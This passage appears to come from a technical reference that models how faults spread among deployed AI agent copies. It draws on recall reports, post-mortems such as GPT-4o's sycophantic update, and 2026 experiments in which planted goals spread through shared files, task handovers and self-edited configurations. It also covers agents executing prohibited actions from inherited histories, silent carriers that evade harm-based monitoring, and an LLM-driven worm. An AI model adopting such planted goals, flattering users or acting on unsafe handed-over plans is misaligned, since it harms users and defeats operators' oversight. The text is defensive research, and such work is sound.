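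Growth in the number of affected copies can be mistaken for contagion, because the trigger may be becoming more common. Suppose more customers adopt a new invoice format every day, and α starts at six in a million per day and grows by a factor of e^0.6 each day. The fleet then has about 400 affected copies on day 10, the same as under contagion. The two curves separate only late, when the trigger has affected 63% of the fleet and contagion would have affected 50%. Press coverage can also make reports grow, because people who read about a fault start to look for it.

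Contagion can also look like a steady trigger. At the SIS plateau in the invented fleet, about 8,300 copies catch the fault every day, so an engineer who started counting then would see no growth. A single contaminated page that every copy reads would also produce exactly the trigger curve, even if another copy wrote it.

Links between cases are better evidence of contagion. If the fault is contagious, the logs of a newly affected copy should contain material from an earlier case, and copies with such contact should fail more often than copies without it. Suppose that 200 of the 2,000 assistants that used a certain folder fail (10%), compared with 98 of the other 98,000 (0.1%). This difference does not prove that the fault spread between them, because assistants that share a folder probably also share a department and a kind of work, and may all have received the same bad invoice.

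Operators can find out whether a fault is spreading between copies or coming from an outside trigger by disconnecting a random half of the copies from shared folders and messages. A contagious fault will spread more slowly in the disconnected half, while an outside trigger will affect both halves equally. Health authorities could rarely run such an experiment, but it causes little disruption here if the copies can work alone for a day.

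### A one-in-a-million failure, a million times

Some failures need no unusual input. An agent's output varies from run to run, and once in a long while it may take a harmful shortcut on an ordinary task. Wu and colleagues call this "accidental mutation" and write p for the chance that it happens at one decision. Each decision goes well with probability 1 − p. If the decisions are independent, the chance that all M of them go well is the product of those probabilities, so the chance of at least one failure is

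P = 1 − Π(1 − p)

where Π means multiplying over all M decisions. If every decision has the same p, this is 1 − (1 − p)^M, which is very close to 1 − e^(−pM). With p at one in a million and M at one million, the result is 1 − e^(−1), or 63%. The average number of failures is exactly one, but some batches of a million contain two or three and 37% contain none.

Wu and colleagues also give a shortcut for rare events, which is adding up the individual chances. At 100,000 decisions this gives 10%, close to the exact 9.5%. At a million it gives 100%, which is too high, so the shortcut is reliable only while the sum is well below 1.

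This formula and the outside-trigger model describe the same process at different scales. If each copy in the hypothetical fleet makes ten decisions a day, α is 10p, or 0.00001 per day. A single copy would fail about once every 270 years on average, and the whole fleet about once a day.

If the fault can then spread between copies, each of those failures could start an outbreak. With R0 = 6, one outbreak in six dies out by chance, so the first one to take off would come after 1.2 days on average. A model ten times more reliable would extend that to 12 days. The delay matters for a product that lasts a month but only a little for one that lasts years, unless the operator also reduces R0.

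A p this small is very hard to measure by testing. Wu and colleagues ran each model on 20 ordinary tasks, and they acknowledge that the sample is too small to detect very rare failures. Even if all 20 runs succeed, the failure rate could be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. Showing with the same confidence that p is below one in a million would take about three million runs without a failure.

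The formula's weak point is its assumption that failures are independent. Wu and colleagues warn that shared prompts, common model versions and correlated loads can cluster failures, and they offer the formula only as a baseline. If the million decisions consist of 1,000 distinct prompts, each sent to 1,000 copies that respond identically, there are only 1,000 separate chances to fail. The formula then overstates the probability of any failure, which drops from 63% to 0.1%. But each failure happens in 1,000 copies at once, so the average is still one failure per million decisions.

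Sharing a version has the same effect. Suppose one release in 100 has a flaw that makes p one in 10,000, and the other 99 never fail. The average p is again one in a million. A million decisions on a new release have a 1% chance of producing any failures, but if the release is flawed, they produce about 100. For a given average p, sharing therefore makes incidents rarer and larger than the formula predicts. An operator who estimates p from a good release makes a worse mistake, because that estimate gives no information about the next release.

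Waymo's robotaxis show this kind of clustering. In June 2026 the company decided to recall all 3,871 cars whose software allowed driverless trips on freeways, because they could drive at speed into construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the filing with the US road safety regulator, gives the share of cars with the defect as 100%. Its dated incidents include one on 11 April and five on 19 April, all in Phoenix, and seven on 18 May in the San Francisco Bay Area. Cars with the same flaw that met similar roadworks on the same day would produce this pattern, and nothing in the filing suggests that one car passed the fault to another.

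Waymo restricted freeway driving after the April incidents until it had improved how the cars handled closures. In May, cars made a different error, driving between the cones that marked a closed lane. The company restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, which kept the cars away from the trigger but did not fix the flaw. It updated the software from 16 to 29 June.

When every copy has the same software, a single incident can be enough reason to act on all of them. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes how, on 20 April, an empty Waymo car detected floodwater on a 40 mph road, slowed down and kept going. The same day, Waymo barred all 3,791 of its driverless cars from driving at times and places with a high risk of such floods.

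### Releasing an update in stages

Staged rollout is the standard safeguard against a bad central update. The operator gives the new version to a small group of copies, watches them for a set time, and then either widens the release or returns the group to the old version.

Suppose the first stage in the invented fleet has 1,000 copies, and a bad update leads to user reports at a rate of 0.001 per copy per day. That is one report a day on average, so the chance of at least one within two days is

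1 − e^(−1000 × 0.001 × 2) = 86%

A third day would raise the chance to 95%. If staff wait for five reports before acting, because they also receive complaints about healthy copies, the chance that they act within two days falls to 5%.

Releasing to all 100,000 copies at once would bring the first report sooner, after about 14 minutes on average. Either way, the bad version runs for an average of 1,000 copy-days (one copy running for one day) before anyone reports it. Staging reduces the harm done after that report. If staff need 12 hours to confirm the fault and withdraw the update, the small group runs the bad version for another 500 copy-days, while the full fleet would run it for another 50,000.

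The calculation assumes that the fault appears in the first group at the same rate as everywhere else. A rare fault that produces one report per million copies per day has a 0.2% chance of being reported in the first stage within two days, and even across the whole fleet the first report would take ten days on average.

Staged rollouts can also miss delayed faults. A two-day stage cannot reveal a problem that appears only after an assistant has stored a month of notes, however large the test group. Other faults appear only after a later change. Google's account of an outage in June 2025, which Willison (2025) quotes, describes new code that went through a region-by-region rollout after 29 May. The faulty part never ran during the rollout because only a policy change could trigger it. That change came on 12 June, and customers of several Google services then saw errors.

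Faults that need contact between copies are especially easy to miss when only a small group has the update. Suppose a new version can pass a fault on, the old version is immune, and R0 would be 6 if every copy had the new version. With 1% of the fleet updated and homogeneous mixing, only 1% of an affected copy's contacts can catch the fault, so R0 is 0.06. At 10% it is 0.6, and the fault still dies out. R0 crosses 1 when about 17% of copies have the update. An operator who went from 1% to 10% to 100% would see no outbreak until the last stage. A better first group is a set of copies that mostly work with one another, such as all the assistants in one office.

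### Bad updates and the time to withdraw them

Company post-mortems give dates for several bad updates. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) covers an update to ordinary security software, a useful comparison because one central file reached millions of machines. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) covers an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers three changes to its coding agent in spring 2026.

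| Update | Released | Withdrawn or fixed | Who could be affected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CrowdStrike detection file | 19 July 2024, 04:09 UTC | 05:27 UTC, 78 minutes later | Windows machines with recent CrowdStrike software that were online in that window |
| GPT-4o | 24–25 April 2025 | Rollback began 28 April and took about 24 hours | ChatGPT users on GPT-4o |
| Claude Code: less reasoning by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April, after 34 days | Users of two models who kept the default |
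| Claude Code: lost reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April, after 15 days | Sessions that had been idle for over an hour |
| Claude Code: shorter answers | 16 April 2026 | 20 April, after 4 days | Users of three models |

The most obvious failure, crashed computers, ended first. Flattery took days to recognise, and slightly worse code took weeks. Five updates from three companies are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern fits the staged-rollout formula, in which the wait depends on how often a fault leads to a recognisable report.

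CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the July 2024 Windows crashes to a flaw in a software version from that February, which supplied 20 input values to a type of detection rule that expected 21. The tests and the first four rule files accepted anything in the 21st field, so the software never had to read it. On 19 July a new rule file required a specific value there, and Windows crashed when the software tried to read past the end of its list.

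CrowdStrike released its main software in stages, starting with its own staff and early adopters, but sent detection files to everyone at once. The flaw in the main software went unnoticed during the staged rollout because nothing could trigger it until a later detection file did. Sending that file to a small group first would probably have exposed the flaw, because machines crashed at the next routine signal from Windows. CrowdStrike has since begun releasing detection files to successively larger groups.

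Doan and Day (2024), in *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft Windows devices*, put the number of affected devices at 8.5 million, an average of about 109,000 per minute while the file was available. Withdrawing the file prevented new crashes but did not restart the machines that were already down. By 29 July, ten days after the outage began, the number of CrowdStrike's Windows installations online was back to about 99% of its usual level.

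The GPT-4o update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI had first tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it because of the user results. A larger test would have produced the same wrong result with more confidence, because it measured user approval, which the fault increased.

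OpenAI thinks the problem came from a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One change added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and this weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check.

By Sunday 27 April, two days after the rollout finished, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's system prompt, which reduced much of the harm before the slower return to the old weights began on Monday. The company has not said how many users were affected. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so the number affected was at most that and probably much lower.

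Anthropic's three changes were harder to find because they overlapped. Each affected different users on a different schedule, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline rather than three separate faults. Early complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and Anthropic's staff and tests did not reproduce the problems at first.

The second change was meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to an idle session. A bug deleted it at every later turn, so the agent kept losing the reasoning behind its earlier actions. The change passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and internal use. Two unrelated experiments hid the symptom from the engineers, who took more than a week to find the cause.

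The third change limited the length of the agent's messages. It had passed several weeks of internal testing, and Anthropic found the damage only when it removed instructions one line at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. The company now plans gradual rollouts and longer observation periods for any change that could make the agent less capable. A longer first stage would have given the idle-session bug more chances to appear, if the test group included people who left their sessions idle long enough to trigger it.

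## Measured spread between AI agents

An operator cannot get the transmission rate β of a contagious fault from a release log. In five studies from 2026, researchers measured parts of this rate by planting faults in test environments. In two of the studies, they first searched for versions of the fault that spread well, so an accidental fault would probably spread more slowly than these figures suggest.

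### Assistants that share only files

*Share-Borne AI Virus* simulates groups of people who each have one AI assistant with a private memory. The assistants cannot message one another, but they read, write and edit files when their users ask, and the users pass the files on. The study covers 36 groups of 3 to 12 people, in settings from customer support to home life, and runs each for 10 to 20 time steps. At the start, one file carries a planted goal, which ranges from a harmless false preference for a soft drink to a weakened security control. All the assistants in a group use the same model. Each group is run twice on each of four models, which do not include the strongest available.

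An assistant catches the fault by reading a file that carries the goal (exposure) and then saving the goal to its memory (adoption). The researchers measured the two steps separately. When a clean assistant read a file, the file carried the goal in 18 to 55% of cases, depending on the model. When the file carried the goal, the assistant adopted the goal in 69 to 100% of cases. The chance that one read affects a clean assistant is exposure multiplied by adoption, calculated for this reference as between 12% and 55% for every model.

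| Model | Adoption after reading an affected file | Assistants affected by the end of a run | Runs in which the fault passed through four assistants in a row |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 69% | 38% | 24% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 76% | 47% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 85% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 98% | 76% |

Adoption depends mostly on the model, but exposure also depends on how far the fault has spread. In the SI equation, a copy's chance of meeting the fault is the affected share I/N, which rises during the outbreak. The 18 to 55% is the equivalent for files, averaged over whole runs. It depends on how many assistants already have the goal and how often they copy it into the files they write. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B copied it into 83 to 86% of their files, and GPT-5.6 Luna and Kimi-K2.6 did so about half as often. When an assistant leaves the goal out of a file,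 nobody who reads that file is exposed through it, so a modest difference in how often assistants copy the goal can lead to a large difference in outbreak size.

The fault's content also influenced how much it spread. When the researchers repeated the test with only security-related goals, the share of affected assistants fell from 38% to 27% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 98% to 91% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Chains of transmission were shorter for every model, and the fault passed through four assistants in a row in only 8 to 39% of runs.

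In all these runs, an outside service kept the planted text intact as it moved between assistants. The researchers also tested a fifth model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, without that service, and counted an assistant as affected only if it kept both the goal and the instruction to pass it on. The fault reached 21% of assistants, and it got as far as a second assistant in 30% of runs. Rewording did little damage, and the fault was lost mainly because assistants with the goal in memory left it out of their next file. This happened in 32% of files at the first step and about 65% at the second and third. An accidental fault has no such service to preserve it, so these lower figures are probably the better guide to accidents, though they come from one model and only 19 affected files beyond the first step.

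### Chains cut short by the end of a run

In 65 of the 69 DeepSeek-V4-Pro runs in which the chain length could be judged, the fault was still spreading when the run ended at 20 steps. Statisticians call such observations censored, and counting these chains as finished would understate how far they could go.

The researchers treated a chain as cut off if every assistant was affected by the end, or if the run ended within three steps of the chain's latest advance. They chose three because 90% of the observed advances had followed the previous one within that time. All other chains counted as having really stopped. The chance p that a chain continues for one more step is then

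p = further steps taken / (further steps taken + real stops)

Suppose ten chains each pass through four assistants, taking three steps after the first assistant, for 30 steps in all. If all ten chains really stopped there, p is 30/(30 + 10), or 0.75. If the end of the run cut off eight of them, only two really stopped, and p is 30/(30 + 2), or 0.94.

With this correction, p was 0.71 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.84 for Kimi-K2.6, 0.93 for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.98 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. At these rates, half of Luna's surviving chains stop every two steps, and half of Kimi's every four. An estimate that did not assume a constant p gave similar results, with 85% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro chains still going at the seventh assistant. Allowing two or four steps for the cut-off instead of three changed the estimates by at most 0.04.

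The p of 0.98 describes the longest chain in each run, not the share of assistants that pass the fault on. That chain continues if any assistant at its latest step affects another. In larger runs of the same simulation, 53% of affected assistants never passed the fault on, yet chains of up to eight assistants formed.

### Thirty assistants over sixty steps

The larger runs used three groups of 30 people, scheduled for up to 60 time steps and about 190 tasks. The researchers planted three affected files with assistants chosen at random and ran each group once on each of four models, for 12 runs in total. The fault reached 60 to 80% of assistants on GPT-5.6 Luna, 77 to 97% on Kimi-K2.6 and 90 to 100% on the other two models.

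The researchers used the logs to trace each case to the last file the assistant had read from an affected assistant, or from the planted set, before adopting the goal. Assistants affected in the first 15 steps went on to affect an average of 1.3 others with GPT-5.6 Luna, 1.6 with GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and 2.1 with Kimi-K2.6. Those affected in steps 16 to 30 caused fewer than one new case each on average with every model, because fewer clean assistants remained.

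These values of R are averages measured in small outbreaks, each based on only 19 to 30 assistants. One Kimi assistant affected 19 others, and without it the Kimi figure would be about 1.4, by a calculation made for this reference. Early values above 1 are almost inevitable in any outbreak that spreads widely. Each affected assistant has at most one source, so the average over a whole run is always below 1, and the early cases must make up for the late ones that affect nobody. The researchers also arranged the schedule so that 65 to 80% of assistants were within three handovers of a planted file, which kept outbreaks from dying out at once. However, assistants affected early kept meeting others that already had the fault, so their average understates R0.

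The median time from one assistant's infection to an infection it caused was 10 steps, and half of all intervals lay between 7 and 16. The interval was the same for every model because it mainly reflects how often the schedule gave each assistant something to do. If every interval were exactly T steps, R would equal e^(rT), where r is the growth rate per step. With the average early R of 1.66 and T = 10, r is 0.05, and the outbreak doubles about every 14 steps. The simulation does not determine how long a step lasts, so the doubling time would be two weeks if a step is a day and 14 hours if it is an hour.

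Growth in these runs was roughly linear, at about one newly affected assistant every two steps. The researchers attribute this to the limited exchange of files and to the shrinking number of clean assistants. The second explanation fits the equations better. A limit on contacts per copy slows an outbreak, but under homogeneous mixing the outbreak still grows exponentially while few copies are affected. With 30 assistants, three affected at the start and an R of 1.66, more than half the group would be affected after two rounds of transmission, so exponential growth had hardly any time to appear. Linear growth in a group this small is therefore weak evidence that an outbreak among 100,000 copies would also grow linearly.

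### Why resetting memory does not end the outbreak

In one DeepSeek-V4-Pro run, an assistant wrote an affected file at step 5. Over the next 41 steps, 14 other assistants caught the fault directly from that file, and some of them passed it on. Together, these cases account for 22 of the run's 30 infections. Resetting the assistant that wrote the file at step 6 would still have left the file there for the other 14 to read.

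Going by the measured rates, a reset assistant would adopt the goal in 69 to 100% of cases if a user asked it to open the same file again. The researchers did not reset any assistants during the runs. They infer from how long affected files stayed in use that resets would fail. The file is a reservoir like the contaminated notes in the invented fleet, but each of those notes affected 2 copies in its lifetime, while this file affected at least 14. It was an extreme case, but one such file can keep an outbreak going.

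An outbreak that spreads through files can also resume after it appears to have ended. In a GPT-OSS-120B run, no new cases descended from one planted file for 23 steps, and then five more appeared. In another run, an assistant read a planted file and did not adopt the goal, but three others read the same file later and did. Those three and the assistants downstream of them made up 25 of that run's 28 cases.

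### Inheriting another agent's unfinished work

A fault can also pass to a copy that takes over a job. Wu and colleagues built RogueHandoff-20, a benchmark of 20 scenarios in areas such as incident response, refunds and medical privacy. In each one, an agent receives the history of a task that another agent started and is told only to continue. The history contains an unsafe plan and a ready-to-run prohibited action, and a protected log records whether the agent carries out that action. For comparison, the same agent also does an ordinary task in that setting and, separately, receives the harmful request directly.

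| Model | Harm on ordinary tasks | Harm after a direct harmful request | Harm after an unsafe history |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

All four models almost never did harm unprompted, but all four often did when the history presented it as work in progress. On three of them, the unsafe history led to harm far more often than a direct request did. GLM-5.3 did harm in a fifth of cases when asked directly and in over half when given the unsafe history, so an operator who tested it only with direct requests might underestimate how often a fault from another copy would lead it to do harm.

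Each figure comes from a single run of 20 scenarios, so the margins of error are wide. The 40% for GLM-5.3-Flash is 8 scenarios out of 20, which is consistent with a true rate from 19% to 64%, according to a calculation made for this reference.

The effect also depended on how much of the history an agent received. Wu and colleagues cut the histories off after a quarter, half or three quarters of the text. With these shortened histories, DeepSeek-V4-Flash did no harm. GLM-5.3-Flash did harm in 6 of the 22 cases in which the shortened history still ended in a complete proposed action, and in none of the other 38. A short message containing a complete action may therefore spread a fault more readily than a long explanation without one.

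DeepSeek's harm rate was zero, but this doesn't show that the agent recovered, because it ran out of time or left the task unresolved in all 60 cases. Subtracting the harm rate from 100% would overstate how often agents correct themselves.

The benchmark covers one handover, and Wu and colleagues did not observe an outbreak of several steps. In their simplest formula, R0 is dq, where d is the number of handovers an affected session makes before it ends and q is the chance that each one succeeds. If q were the measured rate, 40% on GLM-5.3-Flash and 95% on Qwen3.8-27B, R0 would exceed 1 once an affected session made more than 2.5 handovers on the first model, or just over one on the second. But q also includes agents that pass the plan on without acting on it, which the benchmark did not count. Nor did it test whether an agent that carried out the prohibited action would then pass the plan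 on.

### Repeated attempts on OpenClaw agents

Zhang and colleagues projected spread among OpenClaw agents using success rates of 40 to 84%, measured in 2,250 trials, 450 for each of five models. A trial succeeded only if the fault stayed in the agent's configuration, took effect after a restart and passed on to others. The affected agent could make up to three attempts per trial, so the published rates describe a series of contacts and are higher than the first-attempt rates. The last column of the table, calculated for this report, gives the success rate expected from three independent attempts.

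| Model | Success on the first attempt | Success within three attempts | Expected if attempts were independent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 62% | 84% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 78% | 90% |
| GLM-5 | 48% | 56% | 86% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 46% | 56% | 84% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 22% | 40% | 53% |

All five models fall short of the last column, GLM-5 by the most, so an agent that resisted once was more likely than average to resist again. This is partly because the trials used three routes of transmission, and GLM-5 was far more susceptible to one than to the other two. The compartment equations give every contact with a susceptible copy the same chance of transmission, so they overstate the effect of repeated contact with the same copy. *Share-Borne AI Virus* describes a similar case, in which one GPT-5.6 Luna assistant read six affected versions of files without adopting the goal.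 If each reading had an independent chance of adoption at Luna's average rate, about one in 1,100 assistants would do this, and those runs had 90.

Zhang and colleagues also followed 90 chains for up to five steps. The chance that the fault continued at each step was 0.74 when agents had to write the text out themselves, and 0.86 or 0.96 when it travelled as an unchanged page or an add-on package. These differences reflect the route rather than the model. When agents rewrote the text, its instructions became vaguer and less commanding with each step, which weakened the fault. Chains on the route where the fault spread furthest averaged 4.8 steps, so at least three quarters of them were probably still going when the experiment stopped at five.

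### Teams, chains and the choice of model

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that agents adopt and then urge on other agents in ordinary messages. The ideas ranged from a love of whales to the supremacy of AI over humans. The researchers gave teams of six agents a shared software project, planted an idea in one agent on each team and let each agent work for 30 turns. They counted an agent as affected only if its memory file clearly advocated the idea at the end.

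The AI-supremacy idea spread among agents on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 resisted it. Harmless ideas spread on nearly all the models. Ideas spread much more easily when the first agent could message all the others than when it could reach only one, which then had to pass the idea on to the remaining four. Most of the failures happened at that second handover.

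In the other experiment, agents met in pairs, exchanged messages and then lost everything except their files. Each agent that had adopted the idea then met new, clean agents, for up to ten rounds. The planted fault could also be an action, such as leaving an advertisement on the computer. For actions, the success rate dropped slightly at the second step and then stayed about level. GPT-5.4, which had resisted the idea of AI supremacy, was about as susceptible to action faults as Claude Haiku 4.5, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune. Resistance to one fault therefore did not reliably predict resistance to another, so an operator cannot assign a model a single adoption rate.

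How often an affected agent passed on the fault depended on where it had stored it. In 88% of cases, the fault was in a file that the agent loads as standing instructions at every start, and these agents passed it on in 55% of their meetings. The other 12% had stored it in an ordinary file and passed it on in only 17%, mostly because they never raised it with the next agent. When agents did try to pass it on, the recipient adopted the fault in 71% of meetings if it was stored in the instructions file and 55% if it was in an ordinary file (calculated for this reference). As with the shared files, the larger difference was in whether the affected agent tried to pass the fault on.

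Papadopoulos and colleagues give a rule of thumb for these rates. If an affected agent passes on the fault with probability p at each meeting, the number of affected agents grows when each one meets more than 1/p others. That threshold is about two agents at 55% and six at 17%.

Some ideas changed as they spread. In one chain, a call for AI rights became a general custom of treating other agents kindly, and agents kept passing it on at the same rate. The number of affected copies therefore depends on whether one counts agents that spread any version of the idea or only those that still hold the original.

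The setting changed the rates too. Agents with no task and no defined personality were the most susceptible. Those with work to do often got distracted and did not pass the fault on, and agents told that they were on a social network trusted messages less. In a small social network that the researchers built for agents, posts alone did not spread the planted ideas. The researchers also searched Moltbook, a real social network for AI agents, and found several attempts to spread ideas between agents, but none was very successful.

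### A short warning in the standing instructions

Papadopoulos and colleagues added one paragraph to some agents' standing instructions, warning them about self-spreading patterns of thought. Spread in the paired meetings fell to almost nothing and stayed there when the researchers searched for versions of the fault that could get past the warning. The warned agents often persuaded the affected ones to delete the fault from their files. In compartment terms, the warning both lowered β and raised the clean-up rate, which an ordinary patch does not do.

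Zhang and colleagues found much weaker protection on OpenClaw. On four models, they tested three levels of written warning taken from advice that operators already share. General caution cut the fault's success rate from 65% to 55%, and a rule against treating outside content as instructions cut it to 53%. The strongest level, which also told agents never to change their own configuration at anyone else's request, cut it to 37%. The two studies differ in the fault, the models and the wording, so it is unclear which difference explains the gap. One likely factor is that on OpenClaw the fault could also arrive in an add-on package. The strongest warning still let through half of the faults that arrived this way, compared with a quarter of those that came by web page.

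In the OpenClaw projection, where each agent meets five peers per cycle, a 37% success rate is still far too high for the fault to die out. The rate would have to fall below 20% even if half of the affected agents were cleaned every cycle, and to about 1% if only 5% were cleaned. These thresholds were calculated for this reference from the projection's formula. Running the agents' tools in an isolated container did stop the spread completely, because configuration changes disappeared at the end of each session.

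### A week on 33 machines

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) measured spread in real time, whereas simulation steps and interaction cycles have no fixed length in hours. The researchers built a program that uses a language model to break into other computers and copy itself there, and released it in a sealed network of 33 virtual machines. In 15 runs of seven days each, it reached 20.4 machines on average, or about three a day. The chain from machine to machine was 5.1 copies long on average and 7 at most, so a new generation appeared roughly every 33 hours. The count rose in a nearly straight line at first and slowed as only the difficult machines remained. Spread would probably be slower in real networks, because every test machine had a planted weakness and none ran defensive software. The experiment also used a shared pool of processors,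 which avoided delays that an attacker with a single machine might face. Unlike a fault that spreads among deployed copies, the program installs itself on a new computer instead of changing a copy already running there.

### Contact and clean-up rates

These studies measured adoption per contact better than any other part of β. It ranged from 40% to 100% in most of the settings without a warning, varying with the model, the fault and the route. Real contact rates remain unknown, because the researchers set them in every experiment. Under the schedules for the file-sharing groups, assistants received an average of between 1.2 and 4.6 files from others per run. Zhang and colleagues assumed five peers per cycle, and Papadopoulos and colleagues connected each pair of agents automatically.

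The unknown contact rate matters more than the remaining uncertainty about adoption. Suppose that each affected copy in the invented fleet (γ = 0.1 per day) passes material containing the fault to another copy once every ten days, and that recipients adopt it 69% of the time. R0 is then 0.69, and the fault dies out. With one contact a day, R0 is 6.9, and with ten a day it is 69. Varying adoption from 40% to 100% changes R0 by a factor of only 2.5. An operator could measure the contact rate from logs of which copies read which files and messages, without planting any fault.

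The experiments measure only one of the two parts of the clean-up rate, which is how often affected agents lose a fault by themselves. They rarely do. In the file-sharing simulations, 1,473 affected assistants showed no measurable loss over 15 steps. On OpenClaw, the fault survived five restarts in all 90 trials, so the chance of losing it at a restart is probably below 0.7% (the upper limit at 95% confidence, calculated for this reference assuming that restarts are independent). The agents in *Agent Smith* were an exception because they dropped old images from full albums.

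The rest of γ comes from operators finding affected copies and resetting them. None of the five experiments included staff who did this. The cleaning rates of 5% and 50% per cycle in the OpenClaw projection are assumptions.

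## How many copies are affected before anyone notices

Staff cannot start resetting or patching copies until somebody recognises the fault, and a contagious fault keeps spreading in the meantime. The number of copies affected by then depends on how fast the fault spreads and how often affected copies lead to a report.

### Size at the first report

Let δ be the rate at which each affected copy causes a report that reaches the operator. (In the reservoir model, δ was the rate at which notes disappeared.) In the invented fleet of 100,000 copies, let δ be 0.01 per day, so a single affected copy would go unreported for 100 days on average. The results for this fleet are this reference's own calculations, as are the delays worked out below from published dates.

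Reports depend on how many copies are affected and for how long, so the fault runs for an average of 1/δ copy-days before the first one, just as a bad update does. Here that is 100 copy-days. If the number affected grows from one copy as e^(rt), the copy-days that have built up by time t are the area under that curve:

(e^(rt) − 1)/r

The number affected is therefore 1 plus r times the copy-days so far. Since the first report comes after 1/δ copy-days on average, the mean number affected at that point is

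1 + r/δ

With r = 0.5 per day, this is 51 copies, which the outbreak reaches after about eight days. The formula does not include the size of the fleet, so the same number is 0.05% of the invented fleet and would be 5% of a fleet of 1,000. The formula fails only when r/δ approaches the size of the fleet, because the outbreak then runs short of susceptible copies before anyone reports it.

A bad update that reaches the whole fleet at once accumulates 100 copy-days in less than a minute and a half, but by then all 100,000 copies are affected.

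Outbreak sizes vary widely around the average. Half of the outbreaks in the invented fleet are reported before they spread past about 36 copies, but one in 20 reaches about 150 before anyone reports it. Roughly one in six dies out unreported, and the average for the rest is still about 51.

Faster outbreaks are noticed sooner, but more copies are affected by then. In the second invented fleet, with β = 6 and γ = 1 per day, r is 5 per day. The average outbreak there has 501 affected copies at the first report, which comes after about 30 hours. A short detection delay alone therefore doesn't show that monitoring works well.

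Before anyone notices the fault, only routine events, such as sessions ending, contribute to γ. If nothing resets the copies, r equals β, and the average in the first fleet rises from 51 to 61.

### When one report is not enough

The formula assumes that staff recognise the fault from a single report. If they need k reports, the fault runs for k/δ copy-days on average, and the mean size becomes 1 + kr/δ. With five reports, that is 251 copies. The four extra reports take only about three days to arrive, because reports come in faster as the outbreak grows. The wait may therefore seem short to staff, although the outbreak has become five times larger.

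Delays in reading reports have a similar effect. Each day a report waits in a queue multiplies the number of affected copies by e^0.5, or about 1.65, so a one-day wait turns 51 copies into 84. The number keeps growing after someone recognises the fault, until a fix reaches the copies.

The formula also assumes that reports are independent. They may not be if the first affected copies all serve one team, whose members see the same odd behaviour and assume it is normal. Reporting rates also vary between faults. If half of all faults have a δ of 0.019 and half have 0.001, the average δ is still 0.01, but the two kinds reach 27 and 501 copies, for a mean of 264. An operator who put the average δ into the formula would expect outbreaks about a fifth of that size.

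### Copies that carry a fault without showing it

An affected copy can pass on a fault without doing anything that a user would report. The model in *Agent Smith* keeps the two apart: the share of agents that misbehave in a round is the share that carry the image multiplied by the chance that a carrier misbehaves. If s is that chance, and a visibly misbehaving copy causes reports at rate v, then δ = sv and the size at the first report is

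1 + r/(sv)

In the example from *Agent Smith*, 95% of carriers misbehave, so silent carriers make almost no difference. If only one carrier in ten misbehaves at any time, δ in the invented fleet falls from 0.01 to 0.001. The average outbreak then has 501 copies at the first report, which comes four and a half days later than if every carrier misbehaved. Each halving of s, the share of carriers misbehaving, roughly doubles the outbreak's size at the first report and delays that report by one doubling time.

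Some safeguards create silent carriers, which are copies that pass on a fault without causing visible harm. In the OpenClaw experiments, Zhang and colleagues found that blocking harmful execution cut visible harm to zero but reduced the rate of onward spread only from 0.76 to 0.70. If an operator relies on reports of harm, δ is zero in this case, and the fault can spread until there are no copies left to infect.

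Suppose the block is slightly leaky and removes 99% of reports in the invented fleet, while β falls from 0.6 to 0.55, the same proportion by which the measured spread fell. The first report then comes after about 19 days, when roughly 4,500 copies are affected. The harm done by then is no greater than before, because it still takes the same number of visibly harmful copy-days to cause a report. But all of these copies hold a harmful instruction that they could act on if an engineer changed the block.

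The remedy is to count blocked attempts as reports. Wu and colleagues suggest that monitors look for repeated denied actions, unexpected writes to shared storage, and unsafe plans that persist after a correction. Copies can show all of these signs without having done visible harm. Wu and colleagues also want the logs kept out of the monitored agents' control.

A fault's spread can reveal it. *Visibility-Aware Optimal Contagion of Malware Epidemics* (Eshghi, Sarkar and Venkatesh, 2015) models a computer virus with two variants. The aggressive variant spreads at every contact, which creates unusual traffic that the defender can see. The passive variant does damage but never spreads, so the defender can't see it. The defender cannot test individual machines and has no patch.

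Eshghi and colleagues proved that the best plan for an attacker who wants to do damage without being seen is to spread only the aggressive variant until a certain time, then only the passive one. In one version of the model, the attacker can also turn aggressive infections passive, so visible traffic can fall while the total number of infected machines keeps rising, and a defender could mistake that fall for the end of the outbreak.

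An accidental fault can also leave quiet copies, even though no attacker times the switch. In the file-sharing simulations, many affected assistants never passed the fault on. Monitoring only for onward spread would have missed them, and checking for harm alone would miss a different group.

### False alarms and needless halts

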